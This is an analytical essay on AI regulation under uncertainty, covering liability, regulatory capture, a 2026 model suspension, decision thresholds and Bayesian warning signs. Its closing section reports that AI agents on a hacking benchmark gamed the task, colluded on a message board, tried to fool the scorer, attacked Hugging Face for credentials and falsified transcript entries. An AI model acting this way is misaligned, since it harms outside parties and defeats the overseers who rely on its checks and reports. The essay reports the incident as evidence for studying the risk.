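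Even liability, the mildest of the rules in dispute, can suppress useful products. In 1990 Vitek, a maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied the material. Other suppliers feared being sued too and stopped selling to makers of any kind of implant. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, the products at the centre of the lawsuits, and still found that implant patents fell 36 per cent relative to the others.

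American implant makers also did worse than foreign ones, which could buy materials elsewhere. This suggests that the cause was the loss of suppliers, not a fall in demand. In 1998 Congress exempted the suppliers from liability, and patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the value of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting any gain in safety.

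*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites Galasso and Luo (2022) in putting the fall at 35 per cent, and attributes it to a potential extension of legal liability. The 2019 draft instead describes a wave of lawsuits against suppliers under existing law, a difference that matters when applying the finding. The damage came from making a large company liable for a small and risky part of its business. An AI developer might likewise stop selling its model to medical start-ups if each could expose the developer to lawsuits that cost more than the revenue from that customer.

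Liability does not usually have this effect. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies in which higher liability was associated with more research and patents on average, because companies invested in safer designs. A Cato Institute research brief reports that patents for medical instruments fell by about 14 per cent in states that capped damages for pain and suffering. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo find that lawsuits against device makers did not slow their patenting and seem to have led them to develop safer products. The implant case therefore mainly shows the need to choose carefully who is liable.

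### Rules that protect the firms they regulate

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A rule that keeps out new competitors might cost each customer a few dollars a year and earn each established firm millions. The firms therefore hire lobbyists and follow every hearing, while customers have little reason to find out that the rule exists, so politicians hear mostly from the firms. Stigler argued that an industry tends over time to acquire regulation that benefits it, and that control over who may enter the market is among the most valuable things a government can give.

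Compliance costs can have the same effect without any lobbying. Suppose a licence for a new AI model costs $50 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork, whatever the size of the developer. That is a quarter of 1 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but half for a start-up with revenue of $100 million. The large company may complain about the rule and still benefit from it, because it has fewer rivals afterwards.

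A slow approval process can be worth a lot to firms that already have their permits, as it was in the market for generic drugs. Mulligan reports that generics sold for 6 per cent less than the branded drug when one generic maker had approval, but 48 per cent less when two did. In 2015 the median wait for approval was 42 months. The FDA sped up approvals in 2017, and the share price of Teva, which held more generic approvals than any other company, crashed that summer. Its chief executive partly blamed competition from newly approved drugs for lower expected profits.

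AI companies have a great deal of influence over their own regulation. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, and 10 said that companies influence academic research. The interviews record what experts believe, so they don't show how often this influence changed a law.

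However, the experts worried mainly that companies would use this influence to get weak rules or none at all. This is the best reply to the argument from capture. Firms that can influence a licensing agency can also influence a voluntary standard or persuade a legislature to do nothing, and a company that expects to do well under the present rules will lobby to keep them. Capture is therefore a reason to design strict rules carefully, for example by exempting small developers from costs that are the same for companies of any size. It favours lighter rules only where firms would find stricter ones easier to exploit.

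The 2026 proposals to slow AI development sharpened the suspicion of capture. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that when Amodei called for coordinated limits in September, the heads of three rival developers endorsed the idea the same day. An agreement among leading sellers to improve their products more slowly is close to a cartel. Each firm can spend less on development without losing customers to the others, and customers wait longer for better products.

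On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

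A cartel and a sincere safety agreement are hard to tell apart because both slow AI development, but some of their terms would probably differ. Firms that mainly want to reduce danger should be willing to admit outside inspectors and accept limits that hurt the leader as much as its rivals, while firms that want profits would prefer private terms and a barrier against newcomers. American antitrust law generally protects competitors who jointly lobby for a public rule, but not those who privately agree to hold back what they sell. This legal risk pushes companies to ask the government to impose the limits, which raises Stigler's problem again.

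### When strict rules reduce safety

A false alarm can also make AI more dangerous, and Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or to uncooperative countries, and a rule that exempts national security would shift it from civilian companies to the military, where there is less public oversight. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, capability could jump suddenly when the pause ends. And if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to support another when they need it.

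The harm from losing a lead depends on how much a developer's care reduces the risk. Suppose a careful developer could release a powerful system now with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. A halt would give it time to cut that chance to 3 per cent, but a careless rival outside the government's reach might release first, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If only the first release matters, the halt reduces the overall risk as long as the rival's chance of releasing first is below about 29 per cent.

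This calculation assumes that careful developers build much safer systems than careless ones, which would be true if misalignment is a fixable defect. If the danger is intrinsic, the careful developer's system might be nearly as deadly as the rival's, so letting the rival take the lead would reduce safety only slightly. It would also achieve little, because somebody would still build the system. People who warn that a less careful country will build advanced AI first are therefore assuming, often without saying so, that care can make AI safe.

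Bostrom believes leading developers are at most a few months apart. He considers it relatively attractive for the leader to pause and use some of its lead for safety work, because this needs no new regulator and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. But such a pause can last at most a few months, which may be far too short if the problem is hard.

Strict rules might also cut off the research that would make strong systems safe. Until such a system exists, researchers can study only weaker predecessors. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress over the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly to the capability and pause just before full deployment.

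The stages in this forecast are assumptions, and MIRI would reject the plan because the system might be uncontrollable as soon as it existed. But if misalignment is fixable, a ban on building strong models would delay the repair as well as the product. A rule that only restricts release would do less harm in that case, because researchers could keep studying the system inside the company. Some problems would still go unnoticed because, as Gans argues, people learn about certain harms only through use.

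### The power to switch a model off

Any agency that can forbid an AI system can abuse that power. Officials might delay a permit for a company that has criticised the government, or favour a company that has hired their former colleagues. Even occasional abuse would give other companies that depend on permits a reason not to criticise the government. Bostrom also fears that enforcing a long pause would require a powerful system of surveillance and control, which could outlast the danger it was built for.

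In June 2026 the US government suspended two of the world's most capable AI models, which provides a real example of a disputed stop. The government feared that people might get past the safeguards and misuse the models, so the case doesn't show whether misalignment can be fixed.

Anthropic had released the two models on 9 June. Perez explains that they were the same underlying system with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had some of the safeguards removed, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, in a programme run with the government.

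On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the company's statement that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed it came from the Commerce Department.

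CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Americans lost access under a rule aimed at foreigners, and so did the cyber-defenders whom the government had helped to equip. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so users lost only what the two strongest models could do and the others could not.

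The government justified the suspension by citing a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. If other models did have comparable abilities, the order added little security, because anyone with bad intentions could have used one of them. Outsiders could not easily judge the dispute, since the government published neither the order nor a specific finding. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

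The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos in late June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July, after training a new filter that blocked the bypass. The suspension had lasted 19 days. Most users got the benefits later than they would have, but for a cyber-defender who missed an attack during those weeks, access returned too late. Nobody has published an estimate of the total losses.

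Some costs continued after the models returned. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to check the nationality of people who use AI. Businesses also learned that the best available model could become unavailable in an evening, so a cautious business may now pay to keep a second supplier ready.

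The government did all this without a licensing law. In an executive order signed a week earlier, it had expressly declined to require approval for new models, and officials used export controls instead. In the same month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT 5.6 at the government's request, under protest and under voluntary agreements. Opponents of licensing can fairly cite June 2026 as an example of what officials do with power over AI companies. But no statute set out what evidence those officials needed, how quickly they had to explain themselves, or when they had to let the models return. A licensing law could set such limits, and a company could then sue if the government ignored them.

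## How much evidence justifies stricter rules

A government can reasonably act before proving that AI is intrinsically dangerous. People insure houses that will probably never burn down because the premium is small compared with the loss. Similarly, a strict rule on AI makes sense when the danger is likely enough, and the rule effective enough, to justify the burden it imposes.

### The action threshold

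Let *p* be the probability that the danger is intrinsic for AI of a given capability at a given date, and let *H* be the expected harm if it is intrinsic and no new rule is adopted. Suppose a rule causes a loss *C* whichever diagnosis is right, mostly through lost or delayed benefits, and prevents a fraction *e* of the harm if the danger is intrinsic.

Without the rule, the expected cost is *pH*. With it, society pays *C* for certain and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *e*)*H*. The rule is the cheaper choice when *C* is less than *peH*, which means

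*p* > *C*/(*eH*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. A more expensive rule needs a higher probability, and a more effective one needs a lower probability.

In an example with invented numbers, *H* is 100. Licensing costs 1 and averts 10 per cent of the harm, so it beats doing nothing when *p* is above 1/10, or 10 per cent. A pause costs 6 and averts 40 per cent, so it beats doing nothing when *p* is above 6/40, or 15 per cent. But a government that could choose licensing should weigh only what the pause adds. The pause costs 5 more than licensing and averts 30 more, so it beats licensing only when *p* is above 5/30, or about 17 per cent.

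| Probability that the danger is intrinsic | Expected cost with no new rule | With licensing | With a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 12% | 12.0 | 11.8 | 13.2 |
| 16% | 16.0 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| 25% | 25.0 | 23.5 | 21.0 |

At 16 per cent, the pause is better than inaction but worse than licensing, so anyone who compares it only with inaction will recommend it slightly too early.

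The formula is simplified in that it treats a rule as costing the same under both diagnoses. If the danger is intrinsic, some of the benefits that a pause gives up were never safely available. If the pause cost 6 in a false alarm and nothing otherwise, the threshold at which it becomes better than doing nothing would fall from 15 to 13 per cent.

### Why a huge harm does not settle the matter

Someone who thinks of *H* as human extinction may conclude that any probability is high enough to justify stricter rules. If *H* is 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold for licensing falls to 0.1 per cent, and a pause beats licensing above 0.17 per cent. But a pause can beat licensing only if it averts more harm.

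Suppose the 40 per cent figure holds only if no careless rival takes the lead during the pause, and that if one does, the pause increases the harm by 20 per cent. If the chance of that happening is one in three, the pause averts 20 per cent of the harm on average, and the probability needed to prefer it to licensing rises from 17 to 50 per cent. If the chance is even, the pause averts 10 per cent, the same as licensing, at six times the cost. No probability would then justify choosing it over licensing, even if *H* were raised to 10,000. If the chance is more than two in three, the pause does more harm than good on average, and a larger *H* strengthens the case against it.

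A person can be 90 per cent sure that the danger is intrinsic and still oppose a pause in one country. Advocates of a strict rule need evidence that it would work, and evidence that AI is dangerous does not show this. Whether a pause would work depends largely on how close the rivals are and whether they would stop too.

### Probabilities that nobody can measure

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this way of deciding in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to "pseudo-quantification", in which a guess gains authority because somebody has put a number on it. They acknowledge that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but argue that governments have to set priorities and already spend little time on other speculative risks, such as an alien invasion.

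Forecasts of an AI catastrophe rest on judgment, with no past cases to check them against. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites research in which the 75th percentile of forecasts was about 100 times the 25th. If the higher figure were 20 per cent, the lower would be 0.2 per cent. In the example, a 20 per cent risk would justify a pause, while a 0.2 per cent risk would be too low to justify even licensing.

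This is a good reason not to base a policy directly on a survey. But a government that declines to estimate *p* still has to decide. If it rejects licensing in the example, it is acting as if *p* were below 10 per cent. The objection also applies to *e*. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but nobody has a track record of forecasting the effect of such restrictions either.

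They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk from AI were negligible, such as better defences against hackers. The side benefits of such a policy cover its cost, so *C* in the formula is zero or less and the policy passes at any probability. Governments should adopt these policies first. But licensing and pauses have a net cost if misalignment is fixable, so a government cannot use this advice to decide whether to add them.

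To choose between licensing and a pause in the example, officials need to know only whether *p* is above or below the 17 per cent threshold. Two people who estimate *p* at 30 and 90 per cent can therefore agree on the choice. If their estimates are 5 and 30 per cent, the threshold falls between them, so they will disagree and may want a method that doesn't use probabilities.

### Minimax regret

One such method, minimax regret, judges each choice by its regret, which is how much worse it turns out than the best available choice would have. A regulator using this method lists the possible situations, finds the largest regret each rule could produce, and picks the rule whose largest regret is smallest.

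Applied to the same example, with the careless rival as a separate possibility, the regrets are:

| | Misalignment is fixable | Danger is intrinsic and a pause averts 40% | Danger is intrinsic and a careless rival takes the lead | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 0 | 34 | 9 | 34 |
| Licensing | 1 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Pause | 6 | 0 | 35 | 35 |

If the danger is intrinsic and the pause works, the total cost is 66 with a pause and 91 with licensing, so licensing has a regret of 25. If a careless rival takes the lead instead, the pause has a total cost of 126 and a regret of 35. Licensing has the smallest maximum regret, so the regulator chooses it.

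Without the column for the careless rival, the largest regrets would be 34, 25 and 6, and the regulator would choose the pause. The method avoids arguments about probabilities, but whoever draws up the list of possibilities has a lot of power over the result, because a far-fetched possibility counts as much as a likely one. Minimax regret is most useful when people agree on which possibilities are serious but disagree about the odds.

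### What extra safety research might buy

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses minimax regret in a model of a single AI developer. The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The developer starts by devoting 50 per cent of its computing power to building stronger models, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

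The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control. The chance of it in any month, if it has not happened already, is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *v*] × e^(−*S*),

where *F* is capability, *v* is how fast capability is rising, and *S* is accumulated safety knowledge. (The e in this formula is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.) The *h* term is the danger of having a model of that capability in operation, which builds up month by month. The *k* term is the danger of moving to a stronger model, which depends on how far capability rises and not on how long that takes. Each addition of about 0.69 to *S* halves both. Slower development therefore gives safety knowledge more time to grow, but also means more months of exposure at each level.

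Gan takes the main risk figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent at full speed, and Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce that chance to 40 per cent. These figures are judgments, and the results depend on them. The regulator may cut the services customers would have received over the 18 months by up to 11.5 per cent, and may not delay any level of capability by more than a year.

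If the developer takes computing power from customers to raise the safety share to about 15 per cent throughout, the risk falls from 75 to 58 per cent. It falls to 51 per cent if the developer does more of the safety research early, with the same total loss to customers. In that case, more than a third of computing power goes to safety at the start, and the share returns to 5 per cent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Early knowledge protects against nearly all of the later danger, and customers lose less from early cuts because the first models are weaker and computing power is still scarce. Stronger models arrive no later than before. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, the same approach reduces it to 14 per cent.

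Gan does not estimate the cost of catastrophe, but even a very low estimate shows what these results imply. Suppose an intrinsic danger means a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, a fixable defect means no chance, and losing control of AI costs society only as much as five years of customer services. The action threshold for the early-safety rule is then about 1.5 per cent. On these assumptions, even a fairly relaxed government should adopt the rule.

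The result depends on safety research being productive. When Gan assumes it is only a quarter as productive, the risk at full speed is 98 per cent, and a rule that gives safety a constant 14.5 per cent of computing power lowers it only to about 97 per cent. With the same price on catastrophe, the threshold for this rule is about 30 per cent, compared with 2 per cent in the main scenario. Gan's case for reducing risk at little sacrifice is therefore weaker the more intrinsic the danger is and the less researchers can repair it.

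In the extreme case where safety research achieves nothing, moving computing power from capability to safety increases the risk, because the developer spends longer at each dangerous level. A rule can therefore have a negative *e* even when the developer has no rival. A complete halt at the start is different in the model, because computing power keeps growing during the halt and the developer later passes through the dangerous levels faster.

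### Committing before the technology is understood

A regulator would have to choose a rule before knowing how well safety research works. To estimate how much this ignorance adds to the risk, Gan compares 13 versions of the technology. In some, safety research is weak, or its lessons apply poorly to stronger models. In others, safety work also improves capability, or the danger continues after the period ends. The regulator must pick fixed shares of computing power that meet the limits on lost services and delay in every version. Regret is how much more likely catastrophe is under those shares than under the best fixed shares for a regulator who knew which version was true.

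With the 11.5 per cent limit on lost services, regret is at most 0.15 percentage points in the ten versions where safety work does not improve capability. It is this low because the regulator knows in advance how much service customers will lose under each rule, and much the same rule is best each time. In the three versions where safety work does improve capability, regret reaches 5.9 points if customers can use all the computing power freed when development finishes. Safety work then brings better models sooner, so customers lose less service than the regulator allowed for. A regulator who knew this in advance would have required more safety research, using up the rest of the allowed loss.

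A rule with little regret can still leave a large risk. In one version, the danger continues after the 18 months, and the chosen rule has almost no regret but leaves a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe. Its regret is low because none of the other rules that Gan compares would have helped much. All the rules complete development at most a year late, so a regulator can use the exercise to decide how to divide computing power but not whether to stop.

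A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), tests how much a government can slow AI development without losing its lead. People who propose slowing AI often promise to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay. The paper assumes a maximum delay of 12 months, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. With that limit, development could last at most 30 months.

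Without any safety knowledge, the final model in this scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the monthly limit allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times to meet the limit, which would take about 17 months even if the developer used all its computing power for safety. The developer also needs some of the 30 months' computing power to build stronger models. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, the government could not keep both promises under any policy and would have to accept more risk or a longer delay.

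If safety research is productive enough, the developer can spend several months only on safety and then follow its original development path. As its computing power grows, that path takes a smaller share of the total, and the rest can go to safety. At the lowest productivity for which this plan meets both commitments, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of five years' services, roughly 35 times as much as under the rule that reduces the risk to 51 per cent.

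### The value of keeping a choice open

The analysis so far covers a regulator that decides once and keeps that decision. A regulator that expects to learn more can benefit from postponing actions it could not undo. Economists call this benefit option value.

AI rules that are too loose and rules that are too strict can both cause irreversible harm. A government cannot recall a system that has escaped human control, or revive people who died while a useful medicine was delayed. Industries can also lock in a bad choice without any catastrophe. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives the example of nuclear power. The US Navy chose light-water reactors for submarines, and private companies then developed the same design for power stations. Heavy-water reactors were probably safer, but by the time the public became worried about accidents, they were too far behind to catch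 up. The value of keeping options open can therefore favour restraint or deployment, depending on which mistake is harder to undo and where new information will come from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) argue for going slowly in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology raises economic growth but might have disastrous uses, and some industries cannot switch back if the disaster comes. Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers the probability that the technology is disastrous. If *μ* is that probability and *λ* is the rate at which a disaster would show itself, *μ* falls by *λμ*(1 − *μ*) a year.

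In their example, the probability that the technology will cause a disaster, *μ*, starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without one, the probability falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. The least dangerous industries adopt the technology first, and adoption speeds up as confidence grows. If the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years.

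If the technology raises growth to 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth justifies slower adoption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model for two reasons. They assume that a more powerful technology does more damage. Most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology also lie far in the future, so a delay now sacrifices a smaller share of them.

The timetable depends on parameters that Acemoglu and Lensman call hugely uncertain. It also concerns how widely industries use AI, while the dispute about misalignment is largely about which systems to build. In the model, society learns at the same speed even if nobody uses the technology.

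Joshua Gans challenges this last assumption, because many harms appear only in real use. He compares the two kinds of learning in a model with two periods. For example, suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but also does damage of 5 if AI is harmful, and the second period counts 90 per cent as much as the first. Without any learning, society should use AI if the probability that it is harmful is below 20 per cent. Now suppose that one period of study has a 50 per cent chance of revealing the harm, and that one period of full use is certain to reveal it. Gans's model then gives these answers:

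| | If society can stop using AI later | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning by waiting** | Use AI now below 20%; from 20% to 33%, wait one period and start if no harm appears | Use AI now below 15%; from 15% to 33%, wait one period and start if no harm appears |
| **Learning from use** | Use AI fully below 32% | Use AI fully below 12%; from 12% to about 23%, start with partial use |

(The January 2024 draft of the paper prints a formula with a sign error that would turn the 32 per cent into 46 per cent. The table uses the payoffs from which Gans derives the formula.)

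At a 25 per cent probability of harm, society should start using AI fully if it can learn only from use and can stop later. If it can learn by waiting, it should wait. If it can learn only from use and cannot stop, it should not start. People who agree about the benefits, the damage and the probability of harm can therefore want opposite policies because they disagree about how society will learn.

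Misalignment does not fully match any one of these cases. The Hugging Face attack supports learning from use, because people could still shut the agents down. But if a system behaved well until it could escape, society would learn little in time from using it or from a year without incidents.

Gans also finds in a later paper that liability after the fact often works better than restrictions in advance, because firms then consider possible harm when choosing what to develop. But in the main case, the harm is at most twice the gain from a single technical advance, an amount a firm could often pay. The result therefore provides little evidence about a catastrophe that would bankrupt the firm many times over.

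### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

AI developers usually know more about their systems than regulators do, which makes it harder to act on new information. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) show that a simple tax on research can work very badly in these conditions. Each month without a disaster makes the firm slightly more optimistic, and it may become just optimistic enough to pay the tax and continue when society would prefer it to stop. A fixed upper limit prevents this because the firm cannot exceed it, however optimistic it becomes.

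Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both by waiting and by increasing the scale of a technology. They recommend an adaptive cap. At each date, the regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology, given what it knows and what it might learn later. The firm may stop anywhere below the cap and pays no tax.

Suppose a technology can have any level from 1 to 10, and the regulator would choose level 4 this year on present evidence, so it sets the cap at 4. If next year's evidence is reassuring, it might raise the cap to 6, and if the evidence is bad, it can leave the cap at 4. The cap never falls, because Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can undo a level once the firm has reached it.

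Their first theorem is that no rule gives society a better guarantee than the adaptive cap. A rule's guarantee is the result for society when the firm has whatever private knowledge and preferences make that result worst. The proof starts with a firm that knows no more than the regulator. No rule can then do better than the regulator making the decisions itself, and the adaptive cap achieves the same result. A firm that knows more might stop below the cap because it has private bad news. In the model, the firm gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure, so any news bad enough to stop the firm is bad enough that society would want it to stop too.

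The second theorem shows that if a technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive cap is the only rule that gives the best guarantee and that the regulator would never later want to replace. Other rules with the same guarantee might promise the firm a payment for continuing up to the cap. But the regulator would later do better to cancel the payment, because the firm would then be more willing to stop if it had bad news. A firm that expected this would not trust the promise. The adaptive cap does not rely on promises about the future, because it always matches what the regulator wants at the time.

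These results assume that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is at least as willing as society to take risks. A firm more cautious than society might stop too early and waste a good technology. The results also depend on irreversibility, which gives the firm and the regulator a reason to hold back while they learn. The regulator must also be able to measure the technology's level and enforce the cap. The model has only one firm, so no foreign rival can overtake it while the cap holds it back.

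The guarantee also does not protect society from the regulator's mistakes. The regulator calculates the cap from its estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies here too. If the estimate is far too low, the cap will be too high. Unlike with a one-off decision, the regulator can hold the cap where it is when bad news arrives, but this helps only if the news comes before the firm has reached a dangerous level.

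Safety research can give a regulator a reason to wait even if the regulator expects to learn nothing new about the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that both theorems still hold if a harmful technology can become safe over time, with repairs coming more slowly at higher levels.

Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the cap for AI should be. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack. The attack should make a regulator reconsider the cap, though it does not show that the letter was right about 2023. How much weight the regulator should give it depends on how much more likely such an attack is if the danger is intrinsic to capability than if misalignment is a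 fixable defect.

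## Which warning signs tell the two diagnoses apart

An event is evidence for one diagnosis only if it is more likely under that diagnosis than under the other. Engineers expect prototypes to fail, so even alarming misbehavior in a test can leave both diagnoses as plausible as they were before. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the event if the danger is intrinsic, divided by the chance of seeing it if the defect is fixable. The event is a warning sign if the ratio is above 1, reassuring if it is below 1, and not evidence either way if it is exactly 1.

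### Two signs and a 5 per cent starting point

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger is intrinsic, which means odds of 1 to 19. Then a repair that worked on one model fails on its more capable successor, and the regulator judges this three times as likely if the danger is intrinsic. A model also attacks an outside computer that nobody told it to touch, which the regulator judges twice as likely. To update, the regulator multiplies the odds by both ratios:

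(1/19) × 3 × 2 = 6/19.

Odds of 6 to 19 are a probability of 6/25, or 24 per cent. In the earlier example, licensing was worthwhile above 10 per cent and a pause was better than licensing above about 17 per cent, so the regulator should now choose a pause.

The multiplication works only if the signs are independent under either diagnosis, so that seeing one does not make the other more likely. Suppose a single mistake in the test environment both spoiled the repair and let the model reach the outside computer. The attack then adds no evidence beyond the failed repair, and the odds stay at 3 to 19, a probability of 14 per cent, which is enough only for licensing. Most real signs are partly dependent. After the failed repair, the attack has to multiply the odds by only 1.27 to justify a pause, so a little new evidence can be enough to change the decision.

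Suppose that, of 2,000 situations like this one, 100 involve an intrinsic danger and the rest a fixable defect. Suppose also that the repair fails in 60 per cent of the intrinsic cases and 20 per cent of the fixable ones, and that the attack happens in 50 per cent of the intrinsic cases and 25 per cent of the fixable ones.

| What the regulator sees | Intrinsic cases | Fixable cases | Probability that the danger is intrinsic |
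|---|---|---|---|
| Failed repair and attack | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| Failed repair only | 30 | 285 | 9.5% |
| Attack only | 20 | 380 | 5% |
| Neither | 20 | 1,140 | 1.7% |

If the regulator paused whenever both signs appeared, 95 of every 125 pauses would be false alarms. Pausing would still lead to less expected harm than not pausing, because the harm in the other 30 cases is so much larger. When a repair has failed but the regulator has looked for an attack and found none, the probability of an intrinsic danger is 9.5 per cent, down from 14 per cent before the search. The regulator would not pause for 70 of the 100 intrinsic dangers, because they never show both signs.

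The starting probability matters as much as the signs. Someone who began at 1 per cent would reach only 6 per cent after seeing both signs, which is too low to justify even licensing. MIRI starts at over 90 per cent, so it would want a pause even without seeing either sign.

The ratios for real events are judgments, and Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about guesses presented as numbers applies to them too. But to estimate a ratio, people have to work out how the event would look if the diagnosis they reject were correct, a step they might otherwise skip.

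### What the OpenAI agents did, and why

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. In an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs, the flaw cannot be used to break in, so an honest agent cannot succeed.

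The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Most of the agents they studied ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5 per cent ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

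OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. But some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one set up a message board that others soon found. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden data without breaking into anything. But they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail anyone who had not used the intended method, so they began learning how to fool it.

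That search led about 700 of them to attack Hugging Face for details of the scorer or records of earlier attempts. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July without knowing whose agents they were. Perez notes that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. The effort was unnecessary because OpenAI did not check how the agents obtained the data, so they could have received full marks for what they already had.

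METR classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 66 wanted infrastructure or credentials more generally, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, but such objections rarely changed what the agents did. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

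There is a good case that all this was a fixable defect. The agents chased a score, like the boat in the racing game, and their conduct had ordinary causes: impossible tasks, large budgets and missing safeguards. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, which might explain how readily they joined in. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw something similar on a smaller scale when it accidentally made a hacking test impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. If impossible tasks reliably provoke cheating, developers can start by fixing those tasks.

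Agents with a trivial goal, however, went after credentials and control of other people's computers, much as instrumental convergence predicts. But not all of them tried to keep themselves running. Some gave up any chance of finishing their own task to run risky experiments for the group. This counts against simple self-preservation, but we would expect it if the agents were pursuing a shared aim.

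In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, says he thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for full control. METR's evidence fits this, since the agents often reasoned about how to get past automated checks and only rarely about hiding from people. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, but every case METR found was a small experiment.

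A likelihood ratio of about 2 seems fair for the attack. Its scale is surprising on either view, but engineers could remove most of its known causes. The estimate could easily change, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the transcripts, and found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The motive counts came from this kind of model-based analysis, and METR did not have time to check them in detail.

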